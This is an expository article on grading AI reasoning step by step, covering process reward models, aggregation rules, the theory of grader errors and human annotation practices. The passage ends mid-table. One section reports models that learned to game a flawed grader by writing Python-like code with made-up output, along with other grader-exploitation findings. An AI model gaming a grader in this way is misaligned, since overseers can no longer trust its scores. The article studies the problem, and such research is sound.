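# Grading Reasoning by Its Format or Its Substance in Process Supervision

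## How reasoning is graded step by step, and what counts as format

In process supervision, a grader scores each step of an AI language model's written reasoning, and the scores are used to train the model or to choose among its answers. Outcome supervision, the simpler alternative, checks only the final answer. Both matter most in subjects like mathematics and programming, where models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The grader can be a person, a language model with grading instructions, or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained specifically to score steps.

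A grader can usually check a final answer by comparing it with the correct one. A step is written in prose and algebra, so a grader can respond either to how it looks or to whether it is valid. In ordinary solutions, valid steps also tend to look right, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a grader has learned to judge.

### From a trace to a score

Take a small problem: add the odd numbers from 1 to 19. A model might write the following.

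1. The numbers 1, 3, 5, ..., 19 form an arithmetic series.
2. The series has ten terms.
3. An arithmetic series adds up to the square of the number of its terms.
4. So the sum is 10² = 100.

The final answer is right, but step 3 is false. The series 2 + 4 + 6 has three terms and adds up to 12, not 9. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, gives this trace full marks.

A process grader first splits the trace into steps, each of which receives its own grade. A step is usually one line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each line as a step, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line so that the trace would be easy to split. Splitting by line means that layout affects the grading before any step is scored.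 Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that a trace's layout depends heavily on the examples the model trained on, so a step can be a single multiplication in one trace and half a proof in another. Some developers merge neighbouring lines or split the trace according to the model's confidence, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

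The PRM then scores each step in its context:

r_i = PRM(q, s_1...s_i)

Here q is the problem, s_1...s_i are the steps up to and including the i-th, and r_i is the score for step i, usually a number between 0 and 1. Some PRMs output the score directly, while others, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call generative in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write a critique of the step first. Depending on the PRM, the score estimates either whether the step is correct or the chance of still reaching the right answer from that point. Developers measure that chance with rollouts (completions sampled from the partial solution).

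Aggregation is the rule that turns the step scores into one score for the trace. As an invented example, suppose a PRM gives the four steps above 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and gives the three steps of a sound solution by a less familiar route 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65. The choice of rule determines which trace scores higher.

| Rule | Flawed trace | Sound trace | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | Sound |
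| Product | 0.13 | 0.27 | Sound |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | Flawed |
| Sum | 2.80 | 1.95 | Flawed |
| Last score | 0.80 | 0.65 | Flawed |

The PRM caught the false step, and three of the five rules threw the catch away.

The usual argument for scoring a solution by its lowest step score is that one false step ruins a proof, however good the others are. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for this "weakest link" reason, even though the mean did slightly better in its own tests. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The choice made little difference in their tests, where selecting solutions by the product gave a right answer for 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum did so for 77.6%.

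Using only the last score can be justified when r_i estimates future success, because the final estimate already takes in everything before it, and multiplying estimates that depend on each other makes little sense. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this argument and finds the last score clearly better for PRMs that estimate future success. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports the same result and adds that a PRM read only at the last step is in effect an outcome grader.

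Layout also affects the scores that some of these rules produce. Four sound steps at 0.9 each have a product of 0.66 and a sum of 3.6. Splitting the same argument into eight lines at 0.9 each lowers the product to 0.43 and raises the sum to 7.2, but leaves the minimum and the mean at 0.9. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their own product rule has a slight bias of this kind against longer solutions.

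### What the scores are for

Developers use step scores in three main ways. The first is best-of-N, in which they sample N solutions to a problem and keep the one the grader scores highest. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, and the top-scoring solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems.

A grader can also steer a solution while the model is still writing it. Uesato and colleagues did this to produce training examples. They sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and continued until the model gave an answer or had written 15 steps.

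In reinforcement learning, the third use, the score becomes a reward, and the policy (the model being trained) becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Sums matter here because standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the total of the rewards that follow it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examines a real nine-step response in which the first three steps only plan the work and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Summing raised the probability of the planning steps and lowered that of the faulty solution steps, which could easily teach the model to plan without ever solving the problem. Using the minimum instead made every step less likely, and the first incorrect step fell the most.

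Liu and colleagues conclude from the published comparisons that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome graders at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### Why people wanted to grade the process

Ought (2022), a research organisation, made the case for process supervision in April of that year, before most of the experiments. It argued that supervising how a system works is better than supervising its results. In one of its examples, an AI adviser for business decisions, an outcome-based system learns from returns, while a process-based one imitates actions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight", with AI tools helping the supervisor to evaluate them thoroughly.

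Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, on grade-school word problems. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions and a model trained on final answers alone got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a right final answer, annotators found a mistake in 11.4% of the imitator's traces and 19.8% of the other model's. These rates depend heavily on how many annotators had to flag an error. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if both had to, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one was enough. In one clear example, the answer-trained model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the right answer of 12.

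In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels from human annotators. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, using their process reward model (PRM) to pick the best of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on outcomes.

Step grading was attractive partly because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, and partly for safety reasons. Uesato and colleagues argued that it favours reasoning people can follow. They also argued that it gives a system less reason to tamper with the measurement of its results, because later results don't change the reward for an earlier action. Lightman and colleagues hoped to reward a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought" directly. They didn't test this, because they trained only the grader and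 left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. Their approach also depends on the grader learning why people endorsed the reasoning. If it learns only what endorsed reasoning usually looks like, it will reward reasoning for its appearance.

### Telling format from substance

A feature of a reasoning trace is format if it can change without affecting the trace's validity. Wording, layout, tone and the number of lines are all format. For example, replacing "clearly" with "I think" doesn't harm a proof. The order of steps is also format, as long as reordering them doesn't make a step depend on something introduced later. Substance is whether the steps are true, follow from what precedes them and establish the conclusion, so even a one-word change from "ten terms" to "nine terms" is a change of substance.

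Skipped steps are harder to classify as a problem of format or substance. Lee and Hockenmaier separate validity (the step contains no error) from coherence (the earlier steps have prepared the reader for it). If an otherwise correct trace omits step 3, they count step 4 as incoherent but still valid, because a reader could eventually deduce it.

Counting an inference as valid whenever some formal derivation of it exists seems too generous. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* shows that, by this standard, a one-line "proof" that jumps from the axioms to the prime number theorem has no gap. If every inference instead needs an explicit formal derivation, most ordinary proofs have gaps. Working mathematicians accept something in between. Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), which draws on interviews about refereeing, reports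 that authors often leave gaps on purpose.

Hamami also takes up the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs. The author may know the missing steps and leave them out because readers can easily restore them, may never have checked them, or may have in mind an argument that is not a proof. Any of these gaps can be written as "it follows that". A grader has only the text, so it has to try to fill the gap itself.

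A workable convention is to treat an omission as format if the intended reader could routinely fill it in, and as substance otherwise. Validity then depends partly on the reader, so two careful graders can disagree about a line even when neither is swayed by style. Huang and Yang (2025) had this problem when grading olympiad proofs in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their grading prompt separates critical errors, which break the logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is insufficient. They concede that a minor gap "could sometimes be viewed as concise argument", and that their grader sometimes flagged near-trivial statements that mathematicians wouldn't count as gaps.

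The order of steps also raises hard cases. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a PRM partly on steps taken from later in the same solution, which they label as wrong at the earlier point. One example is writing the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications. They grant that such a step may be mathematically valid. Training on these labels teaches the PRM to judge a step in context, but it could also teach it to fail a solver who sees the root without working through the simplifications.

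### One sum, three solutions

The conventional way to add the odd numbers from 1 to 19 is to multiply the number of terms, 10, by their average, (1 + 19)/2 = 10, which gives 100.

An unconventional solution divides a 10-by-10 grid of squares into one corner square and nine L-shaped strips around it, which have 3, 5, 7, and so on up to 19 squares. The pieces cover the grid exactly once, so the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19 is 100.

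The fluent wrong solution is the earlier four-line trace with the false rule about squares. All three solutions end at 100, so an outcome reward can't distinguish them.

| Solution | Format | Substance | Verdict of a format-led grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten terms times their average | Familiar | Valid | Pass, correctly |
| L-shaped strips in a grid | Unfamiliar | Valid | Fail: false negative |
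| "Square of the number of terms" | Familiar | Invalid | Pass: false positive |

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of invalid steps or solutions that it passes, and its false-negative rate is the share of valid ones that it fails. The two rates can differ widely in the same grader. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, one open model, Qwen-PRM-7B, failed about 5% of correct steps but passed about 69% of incorrect ones.

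Some grading schemes include format in the score. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human annotators award up to seven points for the share of a reference solution's steps that a trace covers. If the reference for the odd-number sum is "count the terms, find the average, multiply", the grid solution covers none of these steps and gets 0 out of 7. The fluent wrong solution counts the terms, so it gets 2.3 before penalties. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) uses a grading prompt that scores step validity alongside coherence, brevity and lack of repetition. The last two may well be worth rewarding, but a trace can improve on both without becoming more correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit checks where possible, such as verifying the arithmetic, instead of judging plausibility, and points out that most reasoning problems have many solution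 paths.

A grader may score a wrong step highly because of its format or because it failed to follow the mathematics, so a false positive alone doesn't prove that format was to blame. For example, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues missed a mistake in a solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up as they began. The solution counts five ways to swap matching colours, one per colour, but the right count is ten because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him. The sentence reads well and the slip is subtle, so either could explain the high score. Rewriting the solution in clumsier words, with the same miscount, would help to separate the two explanations. If the score dropped, the wording had contributed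 to the original high score.

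## What theory says grading errors do to selection and training

The harm a grading error does depends on how the score is used, not on what caused the error. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do much more harm than false negatives because they permanently limit how accurate best-of-N selection can get, while false negatives only slow its improvement. Both claims have a short proof, but each proof assumes there are no errors of the other kind. Neither proof covers the case where false negatives fall mostly on one kind of correct solution.

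### The limit on best-of-N

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt. A grader passes or fails each solution, with false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b. All passed solutions score the same, so best-of-N picks one of them at random.

1. A sample is correct and passes with probability p(1 − b).
2. A sample is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − p)a.
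3. Adding these, a sample passes with probability q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. The share of passed samples that are correct is p(1 − b)/q.
4. The chance that all N samples fail is (1 − q)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. With enough samples there is always a passed solution to pick, so accuracy tends to the share in line 3:

accuracy → p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With no false negatives (b = 0), the limit is p/(p + (1 − p)a), which is below 100% whenever a is above zero, and more sampling does not raise it. With no false positives (a = 0), the limit is 100% for any b below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If p is 0.3, a perfect grader needs 13 samples for a 99% chance that a correct solution passes, while a grader that fails 40% of correct solutions needs 24.

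*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raised the worry about false positives before this proof, for unit tests and language-model judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for any N and shows that false positives lower accuracy by at most N × a. A grader with a low false-positive rate can therefore look almost perfect in a small test and still hit a limit later.

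The limit is also much lower on hard problems. With a = 0.1 and no false negatives, it is 81% when the model is right 30% of the time and 9% when it is right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. When a problem took more attempts before any solution passed, human experts found that more of the passed solutions were wrong.

### When a grader makes both errors

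Agrawal and colleagues' theorem treats false positives and false negatives separately, but their proof includes the general formula, which shows that false negatives also lower the limit when both errors are present. For example, if 30% of solutions are correct (p = 0.3) and the grader passes half of the incorrect ones (a = 0.5), the limit is 46% without false negatives. If the grader also fails 40% of correct solutions, the limit drops to 34%, barely better than the 30% expected from picking a solution blindly.

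It's easier to see why using odds, meaning the number of correct solutions per incorrect one:

odds after grading = odds before grading × (1 − b)/a

False negatives always multiply the odds by 1 − b, but the effect on accuracy can be small if a is tiny. With a = 0.01, the same 40% false-negative rate lowers the limit only from 98% to 96%. It is therefore reasonable to claim that false negatives matter little for a grader that almost never passes a mistake, but not for Qwen-PRM-7B, which passed most incorrect steps in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. PRISM, the training method they propose, produces more false negatives but fewer false positives, and by this formula that helps whenever it raises (1 − b)/a.

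Their best-of-N experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they used a different selection rule. They grouped solutions by final answer, added up the grader's scores in each group, and chose the answer with the highest total.

### Picking the highest score

Iyengar shows that when a PRM gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, the limit is the share of solutions at the very top of the score range that are correct. A grader can be good on average and poor in that range, for instance if it gives its highest scores to unusually polished solutions, right or wrong.

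As an invented example, suppose 30% of samples are correct, and the grader sorts samples into three score bands.

| Score band | Share of correct solutions | Share of incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% |
| High | 89% | 18% |
| Highest | 1% | 2% |

Iyengar's formula gives an accuracy of 30% with one sample and 61% with eight. With 100 samples, accuracy falls to 27%, because the samples probably include a polished wrong solution by then, and it eventually settles at 18%. A developer who stopped testing at eight samples would not see the decline.

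Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that performance with few samples can't in general predict performance with many. This holds for both best-of-N and rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above a threshold. With unlimited samples, the two methods reach the same accuracy.

### Training on what passed

Selection leaves the model unchanged, but training can apply the grader's preferences repeatedly. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes methods such as STaR and ReST-EM, in which developers sample solutions, fine-tune the model on those that pass a check, and repeat. The original methods check for correctness, but a step grader could filter the solutions instead.

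If fine-tuning reproduces the mix of solutions that passed, each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by (1 − b)/a. The permanent limit then disappears, and false negatives only slow training, as long as the grader passes correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. With a = 0.5, raising accuracy from 30% to 90% takes five rounds without false negatives and 17 rounds with b = 0.4.

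In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested it by randomly flipping rewards while training a small model to write Python. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with correct rewards, to 16.0% when the grader failed 70% of correct programs, and to 14.6% when it passed 70% of incorrect ones. The runs were too short to show whether those with flipped rewards would have caught up.

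The analysis so far assumes that grading errors are random. Suppose instead that 10% of correct solutions are unconventional and pass 40% of the time, while the rest are conventional and pass 90% of the time. Each round then multiplies the ratio of unconventional to conventional correct solutions by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The table also uses the earlier assumptions that 30% of solutions are correct at first and that half of incorrect solutions pass.

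| Round | Accuracy | Unconventional share of correct solutions | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 42% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 2 | 56% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 69% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The usual measures improve during this training run even though the grader stays exactly as biased as before. Accuracy more than doubles, and the false-negative rate falls only because the model has nearly stopped writing the unconventional correct solutions that the grader wrongly fails. These solutions become rarer even relative to incorrect ones, which the grader passes more often.

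These numbers are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that the pass rates stay fixed, that fine-tuning exactly reproduces the mix of solutions that pass, and that conventional and unconventional solutions appear on the same problems. If a problem had only unconventional solutions, there would be no conventional ones to crowd them out.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary text, where filtering a model's output by the probability another model assigned it removed nearly every rare word within twelve generations. Favouring rare words kept more of them, but also kept the errors around them. A bonus for unconventional reasoning could plausibly preserve errors in the same way.

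Unusual solutions may also disappear during training when the grader is unbiased. In Rad and colleagues' equations, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even if the grader scores all correct approaches equally. Researchers who observe such a loss in an experiment therefore need a comparison run with an unbiased grader before they can attribute it to grader bias.

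### How a style bonus grows

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − T × KL(new model, original model)

where T sets the strength of the penalty. It is often called a temperature, though it is separate from the temperature used in sampling. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each solution's probability to zero gives log(new probability) = log(original probability) + reward/T + a constant. Therefore

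new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/T)

Suppose the grader gives two equally valid solutions the same score, except for a bonus of d for familiar style. Training then multiplies the odds of the familiar solution relative to the other by exp(d/T). With a bonus of 0.1 and T = 0.05, that factor is 7.4, and an unconventional approach that began at 10% of correct solutions falls to 1.5%. With T = 0.02, the factor is 148, and the approach's share falls below 0.1%. Three rounds of the filtering above have the same effect as a bonus of about 2.4T.

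If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a bonus on every step adds up. At T = 0.05, a bonus of 0.01 on each of twenty steps multiplies the odds by 55. Averaging the scores instead would leave a total bonus of 0.01, which multiplies the odds by 1.2.

Agrawal and colleagues use the same exponential to warn that overrating a flawed step can make it far too likely. The warning is correct, but in the same formula, underrating a correct solution by 0.1 shifts its odds against a wrong one exactly as much as overrating the wrong one by 0.1. This seems to conflict with their statement that the false-negative rate "does not directly harm policy alignment".

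Training also magnifies the effect of the aggregation rule. In the invented example above, the solution with a false step averaged 0.70 and the sound but less familiar one averaged 0.65. At T = 0.05, rewarding the mean would multiply the odds of the flawed solution by 2.7. Their minimum scores were 0.20 and 0.60, so rewarding the minimum would instead multiply the odds of the sound solution by about 3,000.

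In practice, a low T may narrow the model's output more than the formula implies. The formula leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded solutions unchanged, but a real model may be unable to represent that mix. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training will then tend towards a few valid outputs, because it is easier to score highly by concentrating on them. As in the GRPO result, this would remove unusual solutions even with an unbiased grader.

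### Small errors over many steps

Scoring a trace by its lowest step gives the grader more chances to fail a sound solution. Suppose a trace passes only if its lowest step score clears a threshold, and each valid step clears it with probability 0.97. If the errors are independent, a sound 20-step trace passes with probability 0.97^20, or about 0.54. Raising that to 0.95 would require a per-step probability of about 0.997.

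This harms best-of-N less than it seems to, because a 20-step trace with one false step also has 19 valid steps that the grader may wrongly fail. These errors reject sound and flawed traces of equal length at almost the same rate, so the limit barely depends on the number of steps. The main effect is that best-of-N needs more samples.

Compounding does more harm when the per-step pass rates differ by style. If valid steps pass 97% of the time in conventional solutions and 93% of the time in unconventional ones, the chance that 20 valid steps all pass is 54% for a conventional solution and only 23% for an unconventional one. The ratio between them is 0.43, almost the same as the 0.44 that nearly wiped out unconventional solutions in three rounds. The gap of four percentage points per step that produces this ratio might look minor in a grader's test results.

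Grading errors also put longer traces at a disadvantage. If a grader passes each sound step 97% of the time, a sound ten-step trace passes 74% of the time, so training would favour it over an equally sound 20-step trace. Splitting one argument into more lines can lower its chance of passing, since each extra line could mistakenly get a low score.

Grading errors also affect search guided by a grader at every step, since an early mistake shapes everything written afterwards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in a process grader can grow during generation until standard search methods fail badly.

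### What these models leave out

The theory's biggest simplification is its assumption that every error rate stays fixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums using deliberately flawed graders. One grader passed any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the initial false-positive rate was low. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of grader errors and conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also point out that there is not yet a mathematical analysis of errors that models can learn to trigger, like the one for random errors in GRPO.

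The calculations also leave out exploration, which can help or hurt unconventional solutions. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that failed correct answers written in a common formula layout, the models stopped using that layout and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. This supports the view that false negatives only cause delay, but a layout is easy to change, and a model may have no conventional substitute for an unusual proof. Once an approach becomes rare, it is also hard to recover, even with a repaired grader, because the model seldom produces an example to reward. After three rounds in the table above, unconventional correct solutions make up 0.7% of all samples, so a group of eight would contain at least one only about 5% of the time.

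Judges' errors can also be correlated, so adding a second judge helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote of several judges can even lower the best-of-N limit if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

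Developers may need to retrain the grader as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 3.1 for weak models and only 1.2 for strong ones. Fresh labels could restore its accuracy. But if the labeled solutions come from a policy that has already stopped writing unconventional ones, the new grader will have few examples from which to learn that unconventional solutions are valid.

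Finally, many training setups also reward the right final answer. Suppose an answer check removes four in five of the incorrect solutions that would otherwise pass, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.1. With b = 0.4, the best-of-N limit rises from 34% to 72%. But the check doesn't help unconventional solutions, because they and the conventional solutions they compete with both have the right answer. The factor of 0.44 per round and exp(d/T) therefore stay the same. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they used a perfect grader on every tenth training step. This was often enough to recover accuracy where the flawed grader had only held it back, but in most cases the models kept producing the feature that the flawed grader rewarded.

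## How people label steps, and where they disagree

The error rates in the previous section all compare a grader's verdict with a correct label. For written reasoning, that label often comes from a person following a set of rules. The rules differ between datasets, and some require annotators to fail valid steps that are poorly explained.

### What annotators are asked to decide

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including some that contain no false statement.

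Under OpenAI's written instructions for the second phase of the project, which called the labels great, okay and bad, labellers had to judge more than whether a step was correct. A labeller should need only about 30 seconds to verify a great step. If checking a step takes pencil and paper, it is bad because the model hasn't explained it well enough. A step is also bad if it relies on an obscure theorem or suggests something unreasonable for the problem. Tone can matter too, as in OpenAI's example of a borderline step, "Hey, listen, this was great!", which is okay if the labeller finds the tone appropriate and bad if it seems weird in a discussion of mathematics.

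A labeller can therefore give a terse but valid step a negative label without making a mistake. A PRM that learns to fail such steps is fitting its labels accurately.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated alternative next steps. In the second, they read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose convincing but wrong solutions, meaning ones that their current process reward model (PRM) scored highly despite an incorrect final answer.

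| | First phase | Second phase | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most labelled steps are correct even though most of the solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution can have many correct steps before its first incorrect one.

PRM800K's labellers mostly saw high-scoring solutions with wrong answers. Choosing solutions this way is good for finding fluent errors that fool the PRM, but it does little to find valid derivations that the PRM wrongly scores low. The dataset therefore probably contains few labels that would correct a bias against unconventional derivations.

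Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but not a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. To join the second phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to find only the first wrong step, if there was one. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues ignored later steps because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a solver writes x = 2 instead of x = 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong value. A step could also count as wrong for leaving out a necessary justification.

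Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions and told them to check every step anyway. The PRM800K team made the opposite choice. Seeing a reference solution could make annotators more comfortable with steps that resemble it, though neither team measured this effect.

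Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had people grade every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of grading and three of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours, whereas one published example from PRM800K took its labeller less than five minutes. The time human grading takes helps explain why developers also use labels made by models or rollouts.

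The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 model graders against these labels. The table shows the results for five of them as of October 2025.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps passed | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 39.3 |
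| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 78% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 2.5 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so it is low if the grader does badly on either kind. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

Weak graders failed mainly by passing almost every step. By the odds formula in the previous section, a pass from GPT-5 multiplied the odds that a step was correct by 4.4, while a pass from the Qwen PRM multiplied them by only 1.15.

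### One trace under five rules

Suppose a model adds the odd numbers from 1 to 19 and miscounts them.

1. The odd numbers from 1 to 19 form an arithmetic series.
2. There are nine of them.
3. Their average is (1 + 19)/2 = 10.
4. So the sum is 9 × 10 = 90.

Step 2 is false because there are ten numbers. Step 3 is true and doesn't depend on the count. Step 4 correctly multiplies two numbers, one of which is wrong.

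| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, second phase | Positive or neutral | Negative | No label | No label |
| ProcessBench | Before the error | First error | No label | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| Each step judged on its own logic | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Everything after an error is wrong | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

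Hard2Verify labels a step incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, even if the step's own logic is sound. Pandit and colleagues adopted this rule because a competition proof must be correct throughout to earn full marks. Their example for annotators starts with 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Under this rule, both steps are incorrect.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues criticise what they describe as a common assumption in existing labelling methods, that everything after an error is wrong. They point out that a model may detect its mistake and recover. Annotation software can make it easy to label only by the first error. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a default mode in which an annotator labels a whole trace with one click on the first incorrect step.

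The last three rules fail two, one and three of the four steps, respectively. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the trace's mean score is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.25. The minimum is 0 under all three, so the choice of rule matters much more to a developer who averages step scores than to one who takes the minimum.

It also affects error rates on benchmarks. The accuracy figures for Hard2Verify imply that 158 of its 200 solutions contain an error. Each of those has one first error, so the other 622 incorrect steps, about 80% of all incorrect steps, come after it. Some of these later steps contain new mistakes, and others only follow from an earlier one. A grader that judged each step on its own logic would pass the second group, and the benchmark would count each pass as a false positive.

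This convention doesn't explain most of the poor results. Pandit and colleagues described it in their prompts to the general language models, but PRMs don't receive such instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 78% of incorrect steps, so the convention may account for some of those. But it can't affect the search for the first error, which the PRM located in only 28% of flawed solutions.

The labelling rule also affects which scores a developer can trust. Second-phase labelling in PRM800K stops at the first negative step, so a PRM trained on it learns little about how to score the steps after a mistake. In the invented example from the first section, the PRM gave the false third line 0.2 and the line after it 0.8. A developer who used the last score would be relying on the kind of step that a PRM trained this way has learned least about.

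### How often annotators differ

In ProcessBench, three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, almost all because no three annotators agreed. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous on the remaining solutions.

| Problem set | Level | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
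|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | Competition | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures overstate agreement because they leave out the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three annotators were unanimous on roughly 46% of solutions.

Annotators agree less on harder problems, and much less on flawed solutions than on correct ones. Part of the second gap exists because annotators must also locate the error in a flawed solution. There is only one way to mark a solution as error-free, but three people who all think an eight-step solution is wrong can still be counted as disagreeing if they place the error at different steps.

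*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) provides data that helps to separate these cases. The study used questions that require combining facts from several passages, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Six annotators labelled 2,598 model responses, with two working independently on each, and judged whether the passages and the preceding steps supported each step. A seventh person settled disagreements.

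The two annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses. They disagreed much less often about the response as a whole, such as whether the trace was complete enough to establish the reference answer (5.0%) and whether it addressed the question (2.9%). Chu and colleagues point out that there are more chances to disagree about steps, because a response has several steps but only one overall verdict of each kind.

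Annotators agreed on 95.1% of individual steps. However, about 90% of step labels were "sound", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 82% of steps. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.726, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one annotator called a step unsound, the other agreed about three times in four.

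The annotators disagreed about whether the whole trace was sound in only 10.1% of responses. So in most responses with a disputed step, both had found something wrong but disagreed about which steps were wrong. This level of agreement is reassuring for anyone who needs one verdict per solution, but less so for process supervision, which depends on locating the error correctly.

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on whole mathematics answers rather than individual steps, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators independently judged each of 2,000 model-written answers and classified any incorrect one by its earliest error.

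| Judgment | Simple problems | Challenging problems |
|---|---|---|
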